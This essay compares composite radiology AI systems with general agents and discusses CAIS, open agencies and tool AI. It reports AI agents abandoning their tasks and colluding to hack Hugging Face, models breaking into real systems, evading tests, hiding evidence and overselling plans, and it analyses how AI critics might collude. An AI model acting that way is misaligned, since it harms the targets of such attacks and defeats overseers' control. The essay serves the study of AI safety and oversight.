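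A mathematical argument also supports starting with the easiest cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers parties who give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they rate at 30% happen 30% of the time. It shows that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will do worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless the rule practically always defers to the same party. One way to avoid this is to put one party in charge only of cases that are obvious to it, though high confidence alone is not enough to rule out the problem. Another is to measure how the parties' errors are related, which requires joint data that hospitals usually lack.

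For the chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. For one group of findings, the AI should decide nearly all cases alone if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could weigh the AI's prediction correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

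PRAIM simulated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the 57% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 examinations with that tag, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours on these examinations for each cancer found.

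Whether 20 missed cancers are acceptable depends on what radiologists would do with the time saved. A division of labor that works today can also stop working. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. If nobody reads the cases that the AI classifies as normal, a wrong threshold could go unnoticed until the missed cancers cause symptoms.

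Cases are harder to divide between software and a human in a composite system than in a screening programme, which looks for one disease. Suppose a hospital runs eleven programs on each CT scan, and each could safely settle its own question on 80% of scans. If the chance of settling each question were independent of the others, all eleven would be settled on only 8.6% of scans (0.8^11). A radiologist would have to open the rest, and also look for conditions that no program covers. Dividing the work by task may therefore be more practical than dividing it by case. For example, a program could measure nodules while the radiologist decides what they mean.

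### Do the gains last?

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but a human integrator might work with the same programs for years. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun to use AI to find polyps. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

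A fall of six percentage points is large and would matter whenever the software was unavailable. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. Critics pointed out that the centers did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which might have left doctors tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the software's help and searched less carefully, which would probably be easier to reverse.

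A loss of skill would also distort later evaluations. If doctors who normally use AI become worse without it, a new study comparing them with and without AI will find a larger benefit, even if the combination is no better than when the hospital bought the program.

Keeping people alert may be harder still when there is little to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read just those 100 cases, so that half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. A person checking a very accurate program is much like the radiologists in ordinary screening, because the program's errors are rare.

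PRAIM provides weak evidence of this effect. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones, which may be sensible because normal images are easier to read. However, they found only 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations. In the control group, where readers could not see the tag, the rate was 0.23 per 1,000 among examinations the AI had also rated normal. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists had chosen when to use the software. Both groups also sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus meeting, so the readers with AI were evidently not ignoring them.

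A hospital could measure vigilance directly by copying Evans's method. It could add to the ordinary worklist a few old scans on which a program is known to have failed, and count how many of the failures its radiologists catch. If it did this regularly, the radiologists would also see errors a little more often, which might help them stay alert.

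## Which dangers does this design remove, and which does it add?

A composite system could make more mistakes than a general agent and still be safer, if its mistakes are smaller, slower or easier to put right. The table compares a composite system like the one in the emergency department with a general agent that can use a company's computers and the internet. "Measured" means that someone has observed or counted the thing. "Inferred" means that it follows from how the systems work or from evidence on similar ones. "Conjectured" means that it is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

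| Hazard | Composite system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of unintended goals | Very unlikely while each model can only return a flag, mark or score (inferred) | Has happened inside AI companies (measured) |
| Range of actions | A few fixed outputs per model (measured) | Whatever its tools and permissions allow, including by mistake (measured) |
| Speed | A person decides before anything happens to the patient (inferred) | Can act for hours before anyone stops it (measured) |
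| Ease of testing | Good for each model (measured), poor for the whole (inferred) | Poor, because tests cover few situations and the model may notice them (inferred) |
| Tracing of faults | Easy for wrong flags, hard for missing ones (inferred) | Agents have left detailed logs (measured) but may learn to hide evidence (conjectured) |
| Misuse | Little scope for most models, a great deal for some in biology and chemistry (inferred) | Wide scope, since one system can help with many tasks (inferred) |
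| Common-cause error | Models with the same encoder tend to fail on the same images (measured) | Hundreds of agents joined one attack (measured) |
| Gaps between components | Scans that never reach a program (measured), errors hidden in a chain (inferred) | Fewer handovers between products (conjectured) |
| Unclear responsibility | Several companies, a hospital and a doctor share it (inferred) | Fewer parties, but perhaps none that foresaw the action (conjectured) |

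The composite system gets most of its advantages from the bounds on its models and most of its disadvantages from having many parts. A company can keep the bounds with fewer parts. Aidoc's eleven flags, for example, come from one product with one foundation model. This design keeps the outputs fixed and avoids the gaps between different companies' products, but it makes the flags more likely to fail together.

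Splitting the work helps when it keeps permissions separate. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for building AI from deliberately limited agents, using an office assistant as an example. If one agent can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company, an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that make the agent send the data out. If no agent has all three permissions, the attack has to pass through several agents, and the company can monitor or block the connections between them. The paper doesn't test this design experimentally, and it accepts that limited agents may provide less general capability for the same computing power.

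### Goals, actions and speed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had hacked companies from supposedly secure internal environments. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 separate agents found a message board, and 700 of them set aside their own tasks to join the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and reached the files they were after.

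None of Aidoc's flags could do anything similar. The appendicitis model receives a scan and returns a score, and it cannot send messages to other models. Its foundation model may have learned odd tendencies, but they can affect only which scans get a flag. That could still harm patients, but testers would see the harm as an ordinary error rate unless the tendency appeared only on scans unlike those in the test.

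The attack also shows that a bounded task is not enough to make a system narrow. All 700 agents had a bounded task, but their output was not bounded. If a hospital assigned one disease each to eleven general agents and gave them all access to its network, the agents would still be general, even if they only ever wrote about CT scans.

An agent can also do serious damage without a strange goal, just by carrying out its assigned task while wrongly believing it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The safety of a model that can only return a flag depends much less on correct network configuration,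 though the ordinary software around it can still have security holes.

Speed matters because a person can stop only what is still happening. In one incident, an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't end the run until two and a half hours after that. In radiology, a slow response delays the benefit instead of prolonging the harm, because a flag doesn't affect the patient until somebody acts on it.

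### Why a specialist is easier to test

Eleven yes-or-no flags can produce only 2,048 (2^11) outputs for a patient, and testers can examine each flag separately. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 30 steps can take about 10^39 paths. Testing can cover only a tiny share of these paths, and a harmless path may differ from a harmful one in a single step.

A fixed test set also lets experts settle the right answers in advance and lets other testers repeat the measurement on the same version. The program receives little besides the scan, so it has almost no way to tell a test from ordinary work. A general model may be able to tell. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that notices such a test may behave better than usual.

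A test set of a few hundred scans can support only modest claims. If a program makes no errors in n tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.1% for 280 scans. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give one failure in a million uses as an example of the standard that dangerous systems may have to meet. Showing such a low rate by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure. They conclude that testing alone is sufficient only for everyday risks. A triage flag probably poses only an everyday risk, as long as a radiologist reads the scan anyway. The same program would need much stronger evidence if it could start a treatment by itself.

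Evaluators of a general model have to judge what it might do in situations that no test has covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that their developers don't want. One claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

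In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for doing so confidently, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

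METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates research, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low but adds that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

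A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capability has to be made again for every new model, and this is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A specialist's safety also depends on what it cannot do, but its interface sets that limit. If Aidoc replaced its foundation model with a far more capable one, the product could still only send flags. It would need new accuracy tests, but nobody would have to argue that it was too weak to attack another company.

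### Tracing a fault

When a program wrongly flags an appendix, the hospital can find the scan, rerun the same version of the program on it and send the result to the company. A missed case is harder to trace because somebody first has to discover the disease. Even when the hospital finds the error, it may learn little about the cause, since an imaging model usually produces a score without an explanation.

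General agents often leave much more to read than narrow models do. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, because they are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. But reading that evidence takes a lot of work. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of its four incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

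Rein recommends protecting the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as any other security-critical software, because records that an agent could alter would be worthless as evidence. A hospital's record of flags is at little risk from the flagging models, which can't access it. An investigator may currently learn more from an agent's records than from a specialist's, but the specialist's records are likely to remain trustworthy for longer.

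### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish component failures, in which a part does not do what its designers specified, from system failures, in which every part may work as specified but the way the parts interact causes harm. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that system failures often happen because designers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, considering the machine and its immediate users but not the organization around them.

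One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, as designed, when the speed readings disagreed. One of the pilots then held the nose too high, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded, but it was designed to reject readings taken at very low measured speeds, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

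It is unclear how much this confused the pilots, who never mentioned the warning aloud. The rule that silenced the warning was reasonable by itself, because very low speed readings are usually unreliable. But the pilots could easily have taken the silence to mean "no stall" when it meant "no valid reading". A missing flag on a CT scan is ambiguous in the same way. The Überlingen collision, in which two workable instructions conflicted, was also a system failure.

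Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment on separately written programs, developed a method for finding such hazards, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and through which signals. For each signal, they then ask four questions. Applied to a flag for free gas in the abdomen, the answers might be:

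| How could the signal be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The scan has the wrong label, so the program never receives it |
| It arrives when it does harm | A false flag moves a healthy patient ahead of one with a stroke |
| It comes at the wrong time | The flag appears after the radiologist has signed the report |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Another program's notification covers it before anyone has read it |

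Only the false flag would count as an error in the accuracy test that the FDA reviews. The other three could happen with a perfectly accurate program. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found hazards that nobody had recognized. Analysts using the method can still overlook some hazards. It also doesn't estimate how often each hazard will occur, so a hospital would need to measure that afterwards for the important ones.

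Hyland and colleagues concede that many bounded agents together may be harder to predict than one model. They answer that people can read the messages between agents more easily than the inside of a large model. That works for a chain of models if the hospital keeps the intermediate outputs. In a parallel arrangement, the models send each other no messages and interact mostly through the radiologist's attention, which leaves no log.

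Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to trust the AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards and backups. They also want the system to fail safely, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. In theory, triage software already fails fairly safely. *The AI Safety Paradox*, by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, makes a similar point using a bank as an example. An honest teller who follows every rule can still become part of a fraud, so the bank also sets limits and watches for unusual patterns across all transactions. A hospital could similarly set an alarm to go off when a program that normally flags ten scans a day has flagged none. The alarm needs no AI, and it would catch a broken connection that radiologists couldn't see.

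### Narrow models that are dangerous by themselves

Restricting a model to a fixed type of output limits what it can do, but people can still misuse that output. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic helps chemists discard dangerous drug candidates early, but it could also help someone who is looking for toxic molecules. Some biology models raise a similar problem, because knowledge of how a virus or a protein works can be used for both medicine and weapons. This risk may exist even if a model has no goals, takes no actions and passes every accuracy test, since higher accuracy makes it more useful for harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones.

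A human integrator provides no protection if that person intends harm. Restricting access could help. The developer can check who the users are, keep the most sensitive data out of the training set, or run the model on its own computers instead of publishing it. Laboratories and suppliers can also screen what people order. All of these measures burden legitimate researchers, and most are very hard to apply once a model has been published.

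Hyland and colleagues admit that designers may not be able to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. They suggest separating the steps that lead to harm, for example by keeping knowledge apart from the authority to act on it. This approach seems more promising inside one organization, where different people can hold different permissions, than for a published model that anyone can download.

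People can also misuse individually safe models by combining them, as CIP warns. Dangerous narrow models therefore need their own assessment, based on what their output would allow a malicious user to do. The number of tasks a model can perform is a poor guide to this. Anthropic's report covers chemical and biological weapons, but only for the company's own general models, and the maker of a small biology model may never publish anything comparable.

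### Is the person a real safeguard?

A human integrator can prevent harm only if they have enough authority, time and information, and some way to stop the process. A radiologist, for example, has formal authority because the report needs their signature. That authority is weaker in practice if a jury or the hospital's management is likely to treat disagreement with the software as a fault.

The time needed to check flags is easier to calculate. In the earlier example of eleven programs and 1,000 patients, the radiologists received about 325 flags, two-thirds of them false. At one minute each, checking them would take more than five hours, on top of reading the scans. If the hospital doesn't give the radiologists that time, they will have to check less carefully, whatever the written procedure requires.

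A radiologist can check a program's output against the original images, which makes this oversight stronger than many other kinds. A bank employee who sees only a credit score has nothing independent to compare it with. But the radiologist also needs to know which programs ran, which versions they were and how often each is wrong. The radiologist can ignore a single flag, but if a program starts flagging every scan at three in the morning, switching it off may require someone from the IT department. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the overseer disregard an output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

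Critics argue that oversight without these conditions is worse than useless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules make it easier to adopt flawed software because everyone can point to the person in charge.

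The experiments on automation bias support the first objection, though the results vary widely between settings. The perforated colon case described earlier illustrates the second, since each company had an answer ready when the combination failed.

Defenders of oversight reply that this argument applies only to bad oversight. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its results must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. A radiologist who signs reports based only on the programs' flags would fail these conditions, while one who reads the images first and knows the programs' weaknesses could meet them.

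Defenders can also point out that an imperfect check still catches some errors. The chest specialists in Massachusetts seem to have rejected most of their program's mistakes, which would otherwise have gone into the reports. Removing the person would also mean that nobody has to explain the decision to the patient.

Much of this disagreement is about who has to provide the evidence. Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, while many rules are based on the assumption that it does. His demand is reasonable for a composite system, because a hospital can test its radiologists with planted failures. If they catch 90%, the hospital has a real safeguard and can fairly hold them accountable for their decisions. But disciplining a radiologist for a miss won't protect the next patient if the test shows that radiologists catch only 20%.

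## Can specialist services add up to broad capability without a general agent?

A set of programs that reads CT scans can't design a drug, plan a building project or write software, however safe it is. People who see bounded models as a route to very capable AI have to explain how such models could do these things. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has probably made the most detailed attempt, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a growing collection of AI services could do anything people might want from a general agent, without any one agent having all those abilities. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

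### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler begins with how companies develop AI. Researchers choose a problem, collect data, then train, test and release a model, and later upgrade it. These are all human tasks, so if AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over these. AI would then speed up the development of better AI without any single program having to rewrite itself. One program might search for better network designs and another might test them, and the results would go into the next generation of tools. Researchers had automated parts of this work by 2019, although they still had to specify which designs the programs would search.

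This process produces services. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that shares the report's title, defines a service as an AI system with a limited task and limited resources and time to finish it.

Drexler's main example is translation, where the system receives a text and returns a text. To translate superbly, it might need to know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but it has no further goal once the translation is finished. Drexler adds that training for quality and efficiency discourages other aims, because computation spent on them is wasted. Training does create this pressure, but it may never remove a harmful tendency that shows up in one text in a million, because such a tendency uses almost no computation.

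Some services develop other services. Suppose a clinic wants a program that counts malaria parasites in blood samples. A coordinating service first looks for a program that already does this. If it finds only a similar one, a development service can retrain that program on blood samples. If it finds nothing similar, the development service has to collect data, choose a design, and train and test a new program, which makes the first use slow and expensive. Other services would predict whether people would approve of the result, look for security holes, and monitor the program in use.

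General capability then belongs to the whole collection. No single service can do everything, but new services can supply whatever the collection lacks. Drexler writes that a complete, well-connected set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

Adding up specialist tools would not produce broad capability. A hundred radiology tools that each flag one finding cover a hundred findings, and they don't help a patient with any other disease. In radiology, people develop new programs and combine their results. CAIS would have AI do much of that work, so most of its generality, and probably most of its risk, would lie in the services that develop and combine other services.

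### Why this goes beyond a set of medical tools

Drexler expects some services to far exceed human ability, and his examples include aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy. The services don't have to be very narrow, and some would be agents, provided that their tasks were bounded.

A translation program fits the definition of a narrow model, since it has one task and a fixed kind of output. A service that designs spacecraft is harder to classify. It also produces only one kind of output, but there are so many possible designs that nobody could test the service as thoroughly as a program that can only flag appendicitis. Limiting its time or computing power doesn't help much, because any danger would come from the design itself.

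Drexler accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He warns that services could help malicious people, supply addictive products and make dangerous general agents easier to build. Services that depend on each other might also start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. He claims that CAIS gives people more ways to manage these risks and removes much of the reason for building a general agent.

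Drexler also hopes that people could use powerful services to prepare defenses before dangerous agents appear. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why there would be any time to prepare, since someone could join services into a general agent, or hire services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else was using. That answer depends on the claim that services can match a unified agent, which Shah doubts.

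### The open agency model

In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler divides large tasks into roles. Models propose plans, other models criticize them, and agents with bounded tasks carry out the chosen plan. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes that people choose the plan, with advice from AI, and that separate systems monitor the work and report to them.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to cut the average wait for a CT scan from six weeks to two within a year, for at most £3 million. The work might go like this:

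| Role | Who fills it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Managers | They write down the target, budget and deadline, and rule out any cut in emergency scans |
| Propose | Several models | They return twelve plans, including new scanners, evening shifts, a rented mobile scanner and stricter rules for referrals |
| Criticize | Other models | One finds that the evening shifts need nine more radiographers than the group employs, and another that stricter referrals would delay some cancer diagnoses |
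| Choose | Managers | They compare the three best plans, with costs and unresolved objections, and choose the mobile scanner plus a few evening shifts |
| Act | Agents with bounded tasks | One rebooks up to 200 patients a week, and another drafts the rental contract for a manager to sign |
| Monitor | Other systems | After three months, they report that waits have fallen but more patients are missing evening appointments |
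| Revise | Managers | They ask for new plans that deal with the missed appointments |

A general agent could do all of this alone, but its plan might exist only inside the model. If it decided to cancel emergency scans, the managers might not find out until afterwards. In an open agency, the proposing model has to output its plan in a form that critics and agents can use. The managers can change the goal by writing a new request, and no model has a continuing task that the change would interrupt. Each agent can also do only limited damage before someone notices.

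The weakest point is probably the managers' choice. They see only three of the twelve plans and can't easily check the estimates. A model that selects or describes those three plans can influence the result a good deal without breaking any rule.

How developers train the advising models therefore matters. Suppose a plan would save patients a total of 1,000 weeks of waiting if the managers adopted it, and there is a 40% chance that they will. If the developers reward a model for the weeks actually saved, its reward averages 400, and it can raise that average by making the plan sound better than it is. Drexler suggests judging advice by what would happen if people followed it, which would make the reward 1,000 however persuasive the model is. Somebody still has to estimate the results of untried plans, and Drexler accepts that competition may favor systems that tell people what they like to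 hear.

### Would the models collude?

The checks fail if the critics cover for the proposers. A familiar objection to using very capable AI systems to check each other is that they would cooperate against the people relying on them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* answers with an argument inspired by elementary game theory. Collusion needs several parties to cooperate, and designers can choose conditions under which that is likely to fail:

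| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few models | Many models | Use several proposers and several critics |
| A plot that survives some defections | A plot that one defector can ruin | Let any critic expose a bad plan |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Train critics separately and reward them for finding flaws |
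| Free communication | Few channels | Connect only the models that need to exchange information |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier cases |
| Common knowledge of these facts | Little common knowledge | Give each model only what its task requires |

The 2019 report listed five of these conditions, and the later essay added restricted communication. Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to meet most of them. For example, competing proposers produce better plans, and varied critics catch more mistakes.

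In the hospital example, a proposing model could hide a dangerous flaw only if every critic failed to report it. The model couldn't communicate with the critics or identify which of them would review the plan, and it would have no later round in which to reciprocate.

The attack on Hugging Face happened under nearly the opposite conditions. The agents could communicate freely, presumably had much the same training, and succeeded even though many other agents didn't join. The incident is consistent with Drexler's argument, but it also shows that someone has to create the protective conditions and check that they still hold.

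Collusion is harder to rule out when proposers and critics share training, as they may if a company builds them from one base model. Two copies of a model might coordinate without exchanging a message, if each can work out what it would do in the other's place. Drexler considers a case like this and replies that a superintelligent system would realize that others with different knowledge and opposed roles exist, and that colluding with them would be risky. That reply works only if the designers have different models to use, because giving copies of one model different instructions changes their roles but leaves most of what they have learned the same.

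Shared training can also let a dangerous plan through without collusion. Suppose each of five critics misses a certain kind of danger 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it in about one dangerous plan in 3,000. If half of each critic's errors are common to all five, they all miss it in about one in ten. The model that proposed the plan may have missed the danger too, so the failure need not involve deception. Different language models already make many of the same mistakes, as the experiments on correlated errors showed. Rewarding a critic for finding flaws makes it less likely to hide one, but doesn't help it notice flaws that its training didn't prepare it to recognize.

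Even a good critic is useful only if people believe it. Suppose ten critics each raise a mistaken objection to 10% of sound plans. If their mistakes are independent, 65% of sound plans will get at least one objection (1 − 0.9^10), so the managers can't treat a single objection as a veto and have to judge which ones are right. Some objections, such as the shortage of nine radiographers, are easy to check, but a warning about a subtle flaw in a long technical plan may look much like a false alarm.

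### Too weak to matter or too strong to trust?

In a 2022 review of research plans, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to split AI into separate services. Either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, and so are irrelevant, or one of them contains a general intelligence, and its developers must still solve the whole problem of making it safe. He put this to an "imaginary" Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

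Soares uses "irrelevant" to mean unable to help people protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence. He expects less restricted systems to cause a catastrophe before people with separate services could provide that protection. Software that finds cancers is irrelevant by that standard, even though it helps patients.

Drexler accepts the second half of the dilemma in his open agency proposal. He says that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles, so the proposal doesn't depend on keeping the models weak. Safety is supposed to come from the limits on each role, the checks between roles and the small size of each step. The dispute is then about whether those limits would hold for a model much more capable than the people who set them.

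Soares expects that at some point a system's abilities will generalize far beyond its training, but its good behavior won't generalize as far. A model that had long been a reliable proposer might then become unreliable. This would probably do less damage than the same change in an agent with internet access, because a proposer can only submit plans. But the difference would be small if the critics and managers couldn't understand the plans.

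The dilemma seems too sharp as a claim about all services. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes a trade-off instead. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. There may be a useful range in between, though nobody knows how wide it is. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than any human.

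Shah also expected services to come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. His evidence was end-to-end training, in which one model learns the whole path from raw input to final result. In vision and language, this had worked better than assembling a system from parts that people designed.

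Later developments support Shah's view of training. One language model can now translate, summarize and write code, and Aidoc built its eleven flags from one foundation model. Drexler later accepted that language models weaken his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than many services. But a company that trains one general model can still use separate copies of it to choose the plan, carry it out and check the results, and give each copy different permissions.

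A bounded service may also produce a plan with very wide effects. In the same discussion, Dai imagined a service that plans a cure for cancer. Its work ends when it delivers the plan, but the plan could involve deceiving people or even causing human extinction. Shah replied that the danger would then be in the plan rather than the service's behavior, which should make it easier to find and fix, though he admitted that he couldn't really explain why. His reply is fairly convincing if someone reads and understands the plan. Dai worried about a person who skips that step and has machines carry out the plan.

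### Tasks that are hard to divide

Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide easily. As he wrote, he drew on conversations and general knowledge, and kept in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he often revised. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them.

Dividing work among specialist services can lose information, because a handover contains only what the first service puts into it. Suppose a doctor has followed a patient with unexplained weight loss for a year. When a new blood result arrives, the doctor may remember something the patient mentioned in the spring, and the two together may suggest a diagnosis. A service that summarized the spring visit would have had no reason to include the remark, so a later service couldn't make the connection.

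*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem inside current agents. These agents usually combine a language model with ordinary software, called the runtime, that gives the model tools, stores its memory and controls when it stops. The runtime passes information to the model as text or in another fixed format, so the model can't use anything the designers didn't think to include. Small changes to the format can also change how the agent behaves.

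Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, not to modules themselves. He expects a system that learns its own connections to work much better. But if we drop the requirement, he says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination could still be as dangerous as any other general intelligence.

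The open agency model avoids much of this problem because it doesn't have to divide the understanding. One AI model can read everything and write the whole essay or the whole plan. Open agency instead separates proposing, criticizing, choosing and acting. People already divide large projects this way, and Drexler's examples are building a factory and developing a drug. This precedent supports both sides, because it shows that divided roles can produce very complicated things, but every person in those roles has general intelligence.

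Drexler's model is less suited to tasks that require learning while acting. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding changes the plan at once, and a programmer who is debugging uses each failed attempt to decide what to try next. Sending every discovery back through proposers, critics and managers would be far too slow. Drexler would let AI make fast tactical decisions and leave strategic ones to people, because he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. That distinction works well for missile defense, where people can settle the policy in advance, but it is harder to apply to a research project that changes direction through hundreds of small decisions.

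Something also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo thinks an AI overseer that did this would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, but this again raises the question of how well such a division would work. In radiology, the human integrator does the overseer's job, which avoids the danger Ngo describes but limits the system to what a person can follow.

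### Tool AI, Scientist AI and bounded services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a different restriction, tool AI, in a critique of the organization that later became MIRI. One of his examples was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A tool AI could be far better than people at finding the best course of action, but it would show them its results and leave the action to them. His proposal limits agency but allows complete generality, whereas a radiology flag is limited in both. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that tool AIs tend to become agents.

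Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the answers are. Tool AI mainly restricts what people let a system do. Bengio's group wants to go further and train a system that has no goals, because a tool with hidden goals could give misleading answers.

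*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* mentions that Scientist AI could help science and guard against highly agentic systems. As a guard, it could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and simple software could block the action if that chance was above a limit. Choosing the limit is difficult. If the limit is one in 1,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each fall just below it, about ten will cause serious harm, even if every estimate is right.

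The same paper distinguishes bounded services from agents by where control lies. Control includes setting goals, granting permissions, storing memories and deciding when to stop. With bounded services, people and institutions keep most of this control, and the AI plans, forecasts or checks without continuing to act by itself. In most current agents, the model and its runtime share control. In what the paper calls integrated agents, the model learns to handle most of it. The distinction doesn't depend on ability, since the same language model could give advice as a bounded service or act as part of an agent.

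Control can also move into the model without any change to the interface. Developers often train agents by rewarding sequences of actions that succeed. The model may then learn when to stop or try again, which the runtime's rules previously determined. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's tools and permissions might see no difference.

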